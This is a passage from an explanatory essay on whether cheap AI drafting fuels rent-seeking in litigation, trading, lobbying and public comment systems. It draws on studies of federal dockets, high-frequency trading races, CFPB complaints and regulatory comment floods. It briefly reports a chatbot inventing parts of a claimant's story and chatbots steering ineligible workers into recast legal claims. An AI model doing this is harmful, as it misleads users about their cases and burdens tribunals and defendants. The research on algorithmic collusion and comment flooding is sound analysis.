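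iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that when Hatcher tried ChatGPT, it wrote an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement in under ten minutes, made up parts of the story, and suggested how much compensation to expect. He said that weak cases had become harder to identify and dispose of quickly, and that appeal notices now raised many grounds, each of which the commission must address. The commission was already falling behind its target for deciding cases within 12 weeks. This congestion partly harms people with strong cases, who have to wait longer.

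### Why cheaper legal work may not make disputes cheaper

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that advanced AI will not, by default, help people get the legal outcomes they want at lower cost. They expect rules on who may practise law to keep some AI services away from consumers, and they point out that judges and lawyers can read and decide only so fast. They also argue that, because a lawsuit is a contest, a tool both sides can buy leads to an arms race.

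Curl and colleagues' historical example is discovery, the stage before an American trial when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. They argue that discovery did not get cheaper when business records moved onto computers, even though lawyers could search them far faster than paper files. In their account, the number of documents grew enormously, and parties used the volume to put heavier burdens on their opponents.

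Discovery can be more wasteful than contests in which each side pays only for its own effort, because one side's effort raises the other's costs. Suppose a request for five years of emails takes an hour to write and costs the other side $50,000 to answer. Even if the claim is worthless, a company facing it would save money by settling for less than $50,000. AI can make the emails cheaper to review, but the opponent can then ask for ten years of emails, plus chat messages. The burden shrinks only if review gets cheaper faster than requests grow.

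Federal dockets show some signs of such an arms race. In cases with lawyers, the number of entries in the first 180 days rose from 18.2 to 22.5, or 23 per cent. Shah and Levy warn that activity could keep rising on both sides without settling more disputes. But these cases are separate from those in which lawyers oppose pro se plaintiffs, so the increase does not show lawyers responding to chatbots. Docket entries also count documents and hearings, not money. If each document now costs much less to produce, clients could be paying less per case. Curl and colleagues' prediction concerns what clients pay for an outcome, which neither study of federal courts measured.

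### The side that had no lawyer

The arms-race argument depends on both sides already having lawyers. In many disputes one side has none, and a cheap substitute can then do more than cancel out the opponent's work. Under the lottery formula, if a landlord's lawyer has spent nine hours on a case and the tenant has spent none, one equally effective hour raises the tenant's chance of winning from zero to 10 per cent. If both sides have spent nine hours, one more hour from the tenant adds less than three percentage points.

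This imbalance is common in American state courts. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that panellists at a Stanford conference in April 2026 described courts where three-quarters of litigants had no lawyer and judges handled more than 100 cases on some mornings. Many debt cases end in a default judgment, in which the court rules for the creditor because the debtor never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) checked 188 such judgments in Los Angeles and found that 4 per cent of the cases had defects so serious that the court should not have granted judgment at all, 10 per cent called for a smaller award, and 32 per cent contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct first. Debtors with even a little help might have caught some of these mistakes.

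The federal figures show no such benefit for defendants so far. AI seems to have helped mainly people who wanted to sue. Someone angry about losing a job may be more likely to ask a chatbot what to do than someone who ignores a debt collector's letter. Georgetown Law points out that debt collectors can also use AI to file claims in bulk. If they adopt it and debtors do not, cheaper legal work will produce more default judgments.

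A chatbot's value to people without lawyers also depends on how close it comes to replacing one. Shah and Levy cite a randomised study of a Massachusetts court, which Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy published in 2013, as evidence that legal help improves outcomes. Cohen-Sasson cites the same study among warnings that superficial help often doesn't. Both readings are possible because the study compared full representation with limited assistance. A chatbot that only drafts a complaint is closer to limited assistance, while one that also answers motions, tracks deadlines and prepares its user for a hearing would be closer to a lawyer.

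### How much of the new litigation is rent-seeking?

A valid suit, like the tenant's claim for a withheld deposit, can be productive by deterring future wrongs, even though it seeks a transfer. The new litigation is therefore productive insofar as it enforces rights that people could not previously afford to enforce, and rent-seeking insofar as it seeks money without a good claim.

In Shah and Levy's counts, about 2,000 pro se cases a quarter finished within 180 days before AI, including about 390 settlements and 1,200 dismissals by a judge. By the second quarter of 2025, the total had passed 4,000, with more than 900 settlements and 2,500 dismissals. If the cases that people would have brought anyway kept ending as before, roughly a quarter of the extra cases settled and two thirds were dismissed.

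Case outcomes don't reliably separate valid claims from rent-seeking. A defendant may settle a hopeless case because fighting it would cost more, and a judge may dismiss a real grievance because the plaintiff chose the wrong court or left out an important fact. The estimate also leaves out cases that last longer than 180 days, which may include stronger ones. Still, it suggests that most of the additional cases gave the plaintiff nothing and took up the defendant's and the court's time. Pro se cases were already ending this way before chatbots, so AI has mainly increased their number rather than lowered their average quality.

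Wolters Kluwer (2026), summarising the Australian commission's research, says that AI lowers the administrative, mental and emotional barriers that used to make some people give up before applying. These barriers deterred people with good claims as well as bad ones. Hatcher called it "a win in terms of access to justice" that a chatbot can tell a dismissed worker within minutes about the commission, the criteria for a claim and the 21-day deadline for applying.

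The same chatbot may also help people get around the criteria. A worker must have been in a job for a minimum period to claim unfair dismissal, but not to make a general protections claim, which alleges that the employer acted for a reason the law forbids. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* reports research finding that AI steers people who do not qualify for unfair dismissal towards general protections claims. Some of them were dismissed for an unlawful reason and had never heard of general protections. Others have only an ordinary complaint about losing a job, which the chatbot rewrites as a general protections claim. Applicants may not know which group they are in, especially if the chatbot has told them that their case is strong.

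Neither court outcomes nor the number of filings can separate claims with merit from those without. Researchers would have to give experienced lawyers a random sample of old and new claims, with the AI drafting disguised, and ask them whether the facts support each one. They would also need to compare settlements with what defendants would have spent on fighting the case. If most settlements were smaller, defendants would be paying much of the money to avoid the expense of a lawsuit.

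## Does AI in finance improve markets or only speed up the race for the same profits?

Firms automated financial trading long before chatbots, and trading leaves detailed records. In the 1990s, people still arranged most trades. Computers now handle nearly all of them in the main markets. Most of the evidence is about fast, simple programs rather than language models, but it shows which profits firms competed away as their tools improved, and which lasted.

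### Racing to an out-of-date price

Suppose a share trades on two exchanges. On exchange B, a market maker (a firm that buys and sells at prices it posts) offers 1,000 shares at £10.00. A burst of buying on exchange A then lifts the price there to £10.02. For an instant, the offer on B is out of date. The first firm to reach B can buy the 1,000 shares, sell them on A and make £20. Traders call this latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it.

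The £20 comes from the market maker, which is also racing to cancel its offer. Suppose nine other firms try to take the offer and all ten are equally fast. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the market maker cancels first only one time in ten and loses £18 on average. If this happens once for every 100 ordinary trades of 1,000 shares, the market maker has to charge 18p more on each of those trades to break even. All ten firms saw the same public price change, so the winner's trade gives the market almost no new information.

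In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explained why faster technology doesn't shrink this prize. The prize depends on how far the price moves and how many shares are still on offer at the old price. If every firm cuts its reaction time from a thousandth of a second to a millionth, the first to react still makes £20.

Budish and his co-authors studied futures on the S&P 500 share index, which trade in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap between the two prices fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from trading on it barely changed. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes the spending that such profits attract, including a $300 million private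 cable. Budish and his co-authors blamed the exchanges' practice of handling orders continuously and one by one, and proposed frequent auctions instead.

*Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016) found a similar pattern when governments publish economic statistics. Prices of the same two products responded within five milliseconds, and trading intensity rose more than a hundredfold. Fast traders earned roughly $19,000 per announcement on the fund and $50,000 on the future. Reactions had sped up over the years, but profits had not grown. Prices had also begun to respond to the news without anyone trading on it first, which suggests that market makers were getting better at updating their offers in time.

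### How much the races cost

Ordinary market records leave out failed attempts to trade, so researchers could see who won a race but not who lost. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used records that Britain's financial regulator had obtained of all the messages traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other over nine weeks in 2015. The data covered 350 large companies and contained about 2.2 billion messages. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went after the same offer at almost the same moment and at least one of them failed.

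Each of the 100 largest companies' shares had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner usually beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's and won only because of random delays in the exchange's computers. Races accounted for 22 per cent of trading in these shares.

The average race was worth only about £2, and one in five lost money within a second. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They made about 80 per cent of the trades that accepted an offer in a race but had posted only about 42 per cent of the offers accepted, so much of the money flowed to them from everyone else.

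An investor who traded £10,000 of shares paid just over £3 in trading costs, of which about 53p was due to races. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that eliminating the races would cut trading costs by 17 per cent. Scaled up to share markets worldwide, the prizes come to about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how the researchers define a race. This is an extrapolation from a few weeks of trading on one exchange, and it excludes bonds, currencies and futures. Like Krueger's figures, it measures the prize and not what firms spend to win it. Six firms win most of the races, so they may well keep part of the money as profit.

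A language model takes far longer than ten microseconds to read a headline, so it cannot compete in these races, but it can help engineers write the code and design the chips that do. If all six firms get the same help, the races should become shorter and the £2 prize should stay about the same.

### Front-running and defence

Speed also lets firms profit from other people's orders through electronic front-running. For example, a pension fund might send a large order to buy shares on several exchanges at once. A fast firm notices part of the order on the first exchange, buys shares on the second before the fund's order arrives there, and sells them to the fund at a higher price.

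Glode and Ordoñez apply their model of making and taking to dealers who use the same technology to serve clients and to front-run one another. Suppose a dealer earns 5p a share when it buys from one client and sells to another. If it has no matching client, it must trade with other dealers. If its rivals trade first and move the price by 1p, it earns only 4p. A dealer in this position on 40 per cent of its trades loses 8 per cent of its income. Any tool that helps it match its own clients reduces this loss and also helps the clients.

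As in the general model, dealers shift resources towards taking as the technology improves. Even a dealer that never front-runs anyone puts more into speed to protect itself. The Royal Bank of Canada, for example, built a tool that times a large order to reach every exchange at once, so that nobody can trade ahead of it. Goldman Sachs committed more than $100 million to its share-trading technology in 2019. That money pays for better service to clients as well as any advantage over rivals, so we can't tell from the total how much went into the race for the same profits.

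### Expertise that cancels out

Many bonds and more complicated products trade through private bargaining instead of on an exchange, and whoever knows better what something is worth has the advantage. *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) explains why banks would pay for too much of this knowledge.

In an invented example, a bond is equally likely to be worth £104 or £96 to the bank that owns it, and is worth £10 more to a bank that wants to buy it. The buyer names one price, and the seller accepts or refuses. If neither knows the bond's value, the buyer offers £100, the seller accepts, and the buyer gains £10 on average.

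Now suppose the seller employs analysts who can work out the bond's value. It will refuse £100 whenever the bond is worth £104. The buyer gains £5 on average by offering £96, which succeeds half the time, and £6 by offering £104, which always succeeds, so it offers £104. The analysts earn their bank £4, even though the bank accepts the offer whatever they tell it. When the two banks swap roles, the other bank's analysts earn £4 too, so both banks end up where they started, minus the analysts' salaries. Glode and colleagues compare this to a divorce in which both spouses hire the most expensive lawyers.

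The analysts do more damage when markets become volatile. If the bond is worth either £110 or £90, the buyer gains nothing by making an offer that the seller will always accept. So the buyer offers £90, and half the time the banks miss a trade that would have benefited both. Without the analysts, the buyer would have offered £100 and the trade would have gone ahead. Glode and colleagues suggest this helps explain why banks stopped trading with each other in the financial crisis, when mortgage securities became very hard to value.

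They assume that expertise has no other use, and say they don't mean this as a realistic description of finance. The model therefore shows how waste can arise but not how much of it there is. They do cite a 1993 study of labour arbitration by Ashenfelter and Bloom, in which lawyers didn't affect the outcome when both sides had them, but a side without a lawyer was at a serious disadvantage against a side with one.

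AI could make this problem better or worse. If both banks use a model that gives them the same accurate valuation, the buyer offers £110 for a bond worth £110 and the trade goes through. But if each bank trained its own model on private records of its clients' trades, the problem would continue because one side might still know more than the other. Easier analysis would also make it harder for a bank to convince anyone that it had not analysed the bond.

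### Studying companies or studying other traders

Traders can profit from data about a company's fundamentals, such as its sales and debts, or from data about who is buying and selling its shares. If small investors follow a fad and push a share from £50 to £52, a trader who recognises the fad can sell at £52 and buy back once it falls back to £50, without knowing anything about the company.

*Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019) models what happens as data about companies and data about traders' orders become easier to process at the same rate. At first, traders study companies. Few traders are well informed, so there is little to gain from working out whose orders are informed. As more traders become informed, they can profit by identifying the uninformed ones and trading against them. Order data also helps traders filter out the effect of fads on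 the price and infer what informed traders know. This makes prices more informative, which makes order data even more valuable, so traders move away from company research. In the end, the two kinds of data grow in proportion.

Farboodi and Veldkamp's model complicates the usual criticism of this shift. Its prices keep getting better at predicting what companies will pay out even as traders research companies less, because traders extract more from the research that remains. But the model also doesn't support the usual defence, that such traders make markets more liquid (easier to buy and sell in without moving the price much). If tomorrow's traders will have more data, tomorrow's price will react more strongly to news, so a share is riskier to hold today. Buyers therefore want a bigger discount, and liquidity stagnates.

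Language models may help traders more with reading accounts and contracts than with analysing orders, which computers could already do well. That would draw traders back towards company research, at least for a time. But as they learned more about companies, others would gain more from watching their orders.

### The case for modern finance

The best-supported defence is that electronic trading made buying and selling cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues, who criticise the speed race, accept that the change clearly benefited investors overall. Lower trading costs can also help companies, because investors will accept a smaller return on shares they can easily sell. Several studies have found that high-frequency traders supply much of this liquidity, though they also take advantage of large orders.

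But most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. Replacing people with computers seems to have helped investors much more than making the computers faster. Glode and Ordoñez cite a case, studied by Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in which speeding up an exchange raised the cost of trading.

Defenders also argue that accurate prices guide investment. If traders work out that a food company's new product is failing, its share price falls and the company has more trouble raising money for another factory. This benefits everyone if the traders are right, and it satisfies Hirshleifer's condition that information should reach people who can still act on it. Farboodi and Veldkamp cite a 2016 study by Bai, Philippon and Savov that found prices had become more informative. If that is right, Lockwood and colleagues' estimate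 of what finance costs everyone else is too high, because it relied partly on a finding that prices had not become more informative.

Another criticism of finance is that it is full of people who sell skill they don't have. About 7 per cent of American financial advisers have a misconduct conviction or settlement on their record. In response, Berk and van Binsbergen (2019) argue in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* that clients already pay less because their adviser might be a charlatan, and that driving charlatans out would raise fees.

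In a simple version of their model, every client values good advice at £100, and there are far more clients than skilled advisers. If the least convincing adviser still in business has a 10 per cent chance of being skilled, that adviser cannot charge a fee, because plenty of others would take the clients for free. An adviser with a 60 per cent chance of being skilled can charge only £50, since clients would otherwise go to the free adviser. Either way, the client comes out £10 ahead on average. If a regulator revealed who was skilled, those few advisers could charge the full £100, and clients would gain nothing.

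This shows that weeding out bad advisers can hurt clients, but the charlatans still produce nothing, and the skilled advisers bear the cost. The model also assumes that charlatans do no harm and have no more useful work available, so it leaves out the loss that worried Murphy and colleagues, the useful work that people in finance might otherwise have done. The result also depends on skill being scarce. If an AI system could give anyone good advice for a few pence, clients would gain without charlatans keeping fees down.

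### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Some firms now use trading programs that learn from their own results. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports that America's securities regulator has approved a Nasdaq order type that works this way, and that leading hedge funds are also adopting AI for trading. Dou and colleagues used simulations to test whether several such programs would compete with each other.

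Suppose four traders know that an asset priced at 100 is really worth 110, and every 100 units they buy raise the price by 1. If each maximizes its own profit, together they buy 800 units, the price rises to 108, and they make 2 on each unit, or 1,600 in total. If they hold back and buy only 500, the price stops at 105 and they make 2,500. Any one of them could then earn more by buying more, so holding back normally takes an agreement or a threat. Holding back also leaves the price further from the true value, so everyone else learns less from it.

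The programs in the simulations used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. Each one kept a score for every trade size in every market situation, usually picked the size with the best score, and sometimes tried another at random. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively and made more money than traders who competed would have.

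The programs reached this outcome in two ways. When prices clearly showed how heavily everyone had traded, the programs learned to trade lightly as long as prices moved moderately, and to trade heavily for a while after a large move. This works like a threat to punish any program that trades more heavily than the rest. When prices were too noisy for that, the programs made a learning error. A program that traded heavily and had bad luck gave that choice a low score and rarely tried it again, so the score stayed too low. If it had good luck, it repeated the choice until the score averaged out to the right level. The programs therefore gradually stopped trading heavily. Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

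Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and that these programs have none. This is a fair point about the word, and it matters legally because competition law is concerned with communication or shared intent. But prices lose the same information whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

The experiments used a simulated market with a small, fixed group of informed traders. In a real market, a newcomer with the same information could buy heavily and take the profit, and firms change their programs when a rival does better. So the study shows that learning programs can stop competing without being told to, but not that they do so on any exchange. If they do, traders keep the rent instead of using it up in an arms race, and prices get worse.

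### Telling better prices from faster profits

Suppose a company's shares used to climb from £10.00 to £10.60 over the three weeks after it published its accounts, as investors worked through the footnotes. With language models, the price reaches £10.60 the same afternoon. The fastest readers profit at the expense of people who sold that morning. Others benefit from the earlier rise only if they use the price during those three weeks, for example because the company is issuing new shares.

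AI adds more when it finds something other investors would have missed altogether, so that the shares go to £10.90 and the company's later profits justify that price. Researchers could test for this by checking whether share prices have become better at predicting earnings one or three years ahead. The clearest place to look would be among small companies that few analysts follow, where AI should make the most difference by reducing the work of reading about them. On Farboodi and Veldkamp's account, prices could also improve because traders get more out of the same research, so a full test would also look at whether firms were buying more data on companies or more on orders.

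Regulators could also repeat the London study, whose data predate modern language models. If AI has only sped up the race, winners will beat losers by less time than before, but the average race will still be worth about £2. If AI has helped market makers correct their prices in time, races will make up a smaller share of trading, and investors will pay less to trade.

Profits from trading on news read by AI should fade as more traders use similar models on the same announcements, because the price will already reflect what the models find. If these profits persist even though many firms have the tools, the firms' programs may have learned to trade less aggressively. If the profits fade while firms spend ever more on computing and staff to reach the news first, that spending is using them up.

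## Will cheap AI mean more lobbying and more contested public decisions?

Competitors for an import licence or a trading profit often spend a good part of what they hope to win, but interest groups that want something from government seem to spend only a small fraction of what it is worth to them. Tullock asked why in *The Purchase of Politicians* (1972), and economists now call the question Tullock's puzzle. It matters here because AI lowers the cost of research and drafting, which will increase lobbying only if that cost was holding it back.

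### Tullock's puzzle

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) found in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that American defence contractors gave candidates and parties little more than $10 million per election cycle around 2000, while the government spent over $100 billion a year on defence contracts. Most campaign money came from individuals, who gave more as their incomes rose. Ansolabehere and his co-authors found that contributions had little clear effect on how legislators voted, so they concluded that donors mostly give in order to take part in politics.

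The lottery formula can produce spending this low only if effort barely affects the result. For two equal rivals to spend a thousandth of the prize between them, *r* must be 0.002. If one of them doubled its effort, its chance of winning would rise from 50 per cent to about 50.03 per cent. As in the other lottery contests, cheaper drafting would then increase the number of documents but not total spending.

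Companies spend far more on lobbying than on campaign contributions, and some estimates of the return are very high. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, studied a 2004 law that let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a temporary tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35. The companies that lobbied for it saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

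That figure doesn't show what lobbying earned the companies. Any company with foreign profits could use the lower rate, whether or not it had lobbied. The companies with the most money abroad had the most reason to lobby, but they would also have saved the most if others had lobbied instead. The study also covers a campaign that succeeded. If ten campaigns each cost $1 million and only one succeeds, winning $220 million, the average return is $22 per dollar.

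Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated how much lobbying changed the chance that Congress would pass particular energy policies. The effect was very small, but the policies were worth so much that the average return on lobbying was still over 130 per cent. This is far below 22,000 per cent, but high enough that we need to explain why companies don't spend more.

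### What keeps spending low?

Officials have little time, and some lobbyists earn their fees by getting clients a share of it. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had once worked for an American senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. They presumably knew as much about policy as before, so clients had been paying for the connection. If access is the main limit, cheap AI will help more groups prepare a case but will not give officials more time to meet them. More groups will compete for the same meetings, so well-connected lobbyists should be able to charge more.

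Other lobbying supplies information, as when the canners' lobbyist explains what a packaging rule would do to a cannery. A company needs to spend only what it costs to assemble the facts, however much the rule is worth. AI should lead more groups to send more facts about more rules, possibly for less money in total. General briefings will lose value because a legislator's staff can get them from a model, but facts that only the cannery has, such as the cost of refitting its production line, will stay valuable. This kind of lobbying is productive if the facts are true.

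Laws and elections also limit what anyone can buy. Bribery is a crime, many countries cap contributions, and a senator who openly sold a favour could lose the next election. If these limits explain the low spending, cheaper research will have little effect on the largest favours. The law professor Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that legislators also profit by threatening an industry with a costly rule and then dropping it in return for support. AI makes a threatening bill cheaper to draft, but the industry still has to believe that the bill could pass.

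On all of these accounts, cheap drafting should have its largest effect where people can make their case in writing without a meeting and officials must deal with every submission they receive.

### The grant rule and its 500,000 comments

American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it, and consider the comments before they adopt it. In May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed having political appointees review discretionary grants, including research grants, before agencies award them. The government's comment website, regulations.gov, showed more than 98,900 comments on the proposal by 9 July, according to Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments*. The site showed 496,769 when the comment period closed four days later, McKenzie (2026) reported for the American Institute of Physics.

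Much of that jump may not have been real. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that the form asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented. Commenters could enter any number up to 999,999, which the site added to the total. When the two analysts tried this on a land management proposal, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The site also showed 656,575 comments on a maintenance order for one Airbus model, but the agency had posted only four of them.

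In July, Present of Coding's *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) guessed that the true total for the grant rule was close to the 50,000 or so comments then public. That was too low, as OMB had posted 164,654 by October. The other 332,000 in the reported total could be invented numbers, genuine group submissions or letters that OMB chose not to post. The posted figure is safer to quote and still very large. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question in September but did not correct the old totals.

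None of these counts shows how much of the text AI wrote. Comment numbers were also rising long before chatbots. Marcum and Paine (2026) found in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that agencies published an average of about 46,000 comments a year on regulations.gov from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. A small number of proposals drew most of them. In 2017, another agency's proposal on internet regulation received more than 20 million comments, largely from bots. Sending a form letter already took only a few clicks, so AI could not make it much easier.

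AI makes it easy to write thousands of different-looking letters. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, used a language model to classify about 51,000 of the comments on the rule. They found that 94 per cent opposed it and that about 16 per cent were form letters, as were nearly nine in ten of the supporting comments. They concluded that the opposition was mostly grassroots, but they identified form letters by looking for near-identical text, which would miss a campaign that had AI reword every letter. Scientific societies had also given their members online tools to help them write comments. The comments are good evidence that many scientists disliked the rule, but weaker evidence that they objected independently.

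AI text may be rare in proceedings where industry lawyers file most of the comments. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that a detector classed 131 of 144 comments in two telecommunications proceedings as fully human-written. These were technical proceedings without mass campaigns, so the result is weak evidence about disputes like the one over grants.

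### Why agencies don't count votes

American law requires an agency to respond to significant arguments but, as Marcum and Paine point out, not to consider how many comments it receives. Ten thousand letters making the same objection therefore add only one argument, though someone still has to sort them, which is part of the congestion.

Useful comments do affect rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies and used language models to match them to agencies' replies and to changes in the rules. Agencies agreed fully with 25 per cent of the comments they answered and partly with another 11 per cent. They directly adopted wording from 10.8 per cent of the comments matched to provisions they modified, and from 26 per cent of those matched to provisions they added. These percentages leave out comments on parts that agencies kept unchanged,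 so they overstate the chance that an agency will adopt wording from a typical comment. Some of the changes might have happened without the comments.

Spangher and colleagues then asked language models to comment on proposed rules. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched a comment from a person. The models criticised proposals broadly, with fewer citations and less practical experience. Most of them agreed most with government views and least with those of labour unions, and giving a model a persona did not fix this. A union that relies on a chatbot for its arguments may therefore send the agency a weaker version of its own case. This risk is smaller if the union supplies its own accident records and uses AI only to write them up.

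Volume can still have political effects. Newspapers reported the figure of 500,000, and members of Congress notice such numbers. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that high volumes of comments on energy projects and green rules, often produced with AI, had raised fears that they misrepresent public opinion. If that continues, legislators and reporters will probably learn to ignore the totals, and real people who write in large numbers will lose some influence.

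### Complaints that each need an answer

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American agency that handles complaints about banks and lenders, forwards most complaints to the company, which is expected to answer each one. An extra complaint can therefore help the person who sends it even if thousands of others are similar. Cheap drafting should increase the volume of these complaints more than the volume of comments on proposed rules.

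Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports a fivefold increase by September 2026 without giving a starting date. The official counts in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) make a rise of about that size plausible:

| Year | Complaints | Compared with two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | – |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 2.8 times |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 1.7 times |
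| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 4.0 times |

Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Growth was fastest after 2023, when AI was widely available, but 88 per cent of the 2025 complaints were about credit reports, the records that lenders use to judge borrowers. Credit-report complaints grew about 37-fold between 2019 and 2025, while the agency's figures imply that all other complaints combined grew about fourfold.

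Credit reports attract complaints because getting a missed payment removed improves a borrower's credit score, an incentive that has little to do with AI. Some firms therefore charge customers for disputing whatever is on their record. Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026) describes complaints meant to inflate scores, and American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* names a scam that went viral on TikTok in 2025 as another likely cause of complaints. Correcting an error is productive because it lets lenders judge the borrower accurately, but removing a true record is rent-seeking that other borrowers pay for through higher interest rates.

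The CFPB blames the complaints on credit repair firms and bad actors who use AI, while Chen, citing the AI governance researcher Chris Schmitz, credits ordinary people who finally had the tools to complain. It's hard to say how many complaints came from each group. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud in 2025, or 8 per cent of those they received. One credit reporting company made more than 90 per cent of these returns, and it benefits if it can dismiss a complaint as fraud. The agency also worked out its reforms with the three largest credit reporting companies.

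AI seems to help people who use it to write complaints. Shin, Kim and Shin (2023), in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, ran a detector on more than a million complaints and found that 9.8 per cent were probably AI-written by March 2024. Companies gave some form of relief for 49.3 per cent of these, compared with 39.9 per cent of those probably written by people. The gap remained after allowing for the type of complaint, and in controlled experiments, polishing a complaint with AI also made a favourable response more likely. Areas where many people speak limited English took up AI fastest at first, which suggests that some of the gain went to people with real grievances who had trouble explaining them.

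A share of 9.8 per cent is too small to explain why complaints almost doubled in 2024. But the detector flagged only near-certain cases and the data end in March of that year, so AI's share may have grown much larger since. AI probably contributed to the surge, though the official data can't show how much.

### Planning objections in Britain

British residents can comment on a council's local plan, which sets out where building may take place. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists local plan consultations among 84 surges in demand that officials or other reputable sources attribute to AI. Nine in ten of the surges involved longer or more complicated requests, and 60 per cent involved more requests, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. Schmitz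 and colleagues say their method cannot show that AI caused the surges or how large its effect was.

A Guardian report, summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *AI几分钟生成投诉信件，英国公共机构陷入“AI堵塞”核查困境* (2026), covers AI-generated complaints to British public bodies about planning, parking fines and social care. Lawyers who work for councils said most complaints were now ten times as long as before, and the longest ran to about 200 pages. Some letters cited foreign court cases that have no force in Britain, but staff still had to check whether the letters contained a real grievance.

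Councils are responding with AI of their own. Wiltshire Council is considering using it to summarise long emails and draft first replies. Eichler's (2026) *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* reports that the government unveiled two AI tools in June 2026 to speed up planning applications in England. Unpredictable Patterns' *The token race* reports that English councils cite the rise in AI-written objections as one reason for adopting AI, and warns of a race in which both sides use ever more computing power without improving decisions.

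Councils' work may not need to grow in proportion to the length of objections. Planning officers have to weigh planning reasons such as traffic and drainage, so they mainly need the distinct points, which a model can cheaply extract from 200 pages. An objection can still succeed by causing delay, even if it persuades no one. A developer who pays £5,000 a month in interest on a site loses £15,000 if officers need three more months, even if they reject every point. Objectors who want to block housing near their own homes gain from delay, whereas someone who warns about a blocked drain needs the officer to read the warning. These reports don't show that AI-written objections have changed which projects get permission.

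### Where cheaper arguments could matter

An agency that fails to answer a significant point about a proposed rule risks having a court overturn the rule, so groups could gain influence by using AI to find more such points. The grant proposal ran to more than 400 pages, and few people outside law firms and universities would have had time to check all of it. A model can search it for contradictions, missing cost estimates and conflicts with other laws for a few dollars. Opponents of the grant rule are already threatening to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). AI can help small groups make such threats more credible, and it can help groups that mainly want delay overwhelm officials with points just strong enough to need a reply.

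Length will also become a worse guide to quality. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on AI policy, excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages because earlier research had found that such comments rarely contain anything substantive. Individuals wrote at least four fifths of the excluded comments. With a chatbot, they could easily have sent five pages, whether or not they had more to say.

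The largest change may be among groups that could never afford a lobbyist. Suppose a pesticide rule would cost a county's beekeepers $200,000, and a good comment has a 5 per cent chance of getting it changed. The comment is worth $10,000 to them, so they won't pay a law firm $30,000 to write it, but they would pay $500 for AI and a day of someone's time. If they explain how the pesticide kills bees in spring, officials learn something useful. The same calculation would apply to a pesticide dealer seeking an exemption worth $200,000 at competitors' expense.

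Better writing may not be enough for ordinary commenters to match experienced lobbyists. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, asked people to draft comments on a proposed policy with and without a language model. The model made writing easier at every level of education and raised the rated quality of the comments, but it did not help people understand the policy. Education remained the best predictor of how well they understood it. Experienced lobbyists also know which official will decide, and that some arguments work only before the agency publishes its proposal.

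Good comments could have less effect if nobody at the agency reads them properly. Spangher and colleagues report that at least seven federal agencies already use AI to help analyse comments. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog warns that an agency could seem to comply perfectly with the law even if no official had read the best comments in full.

### The AI industry's own lobbying

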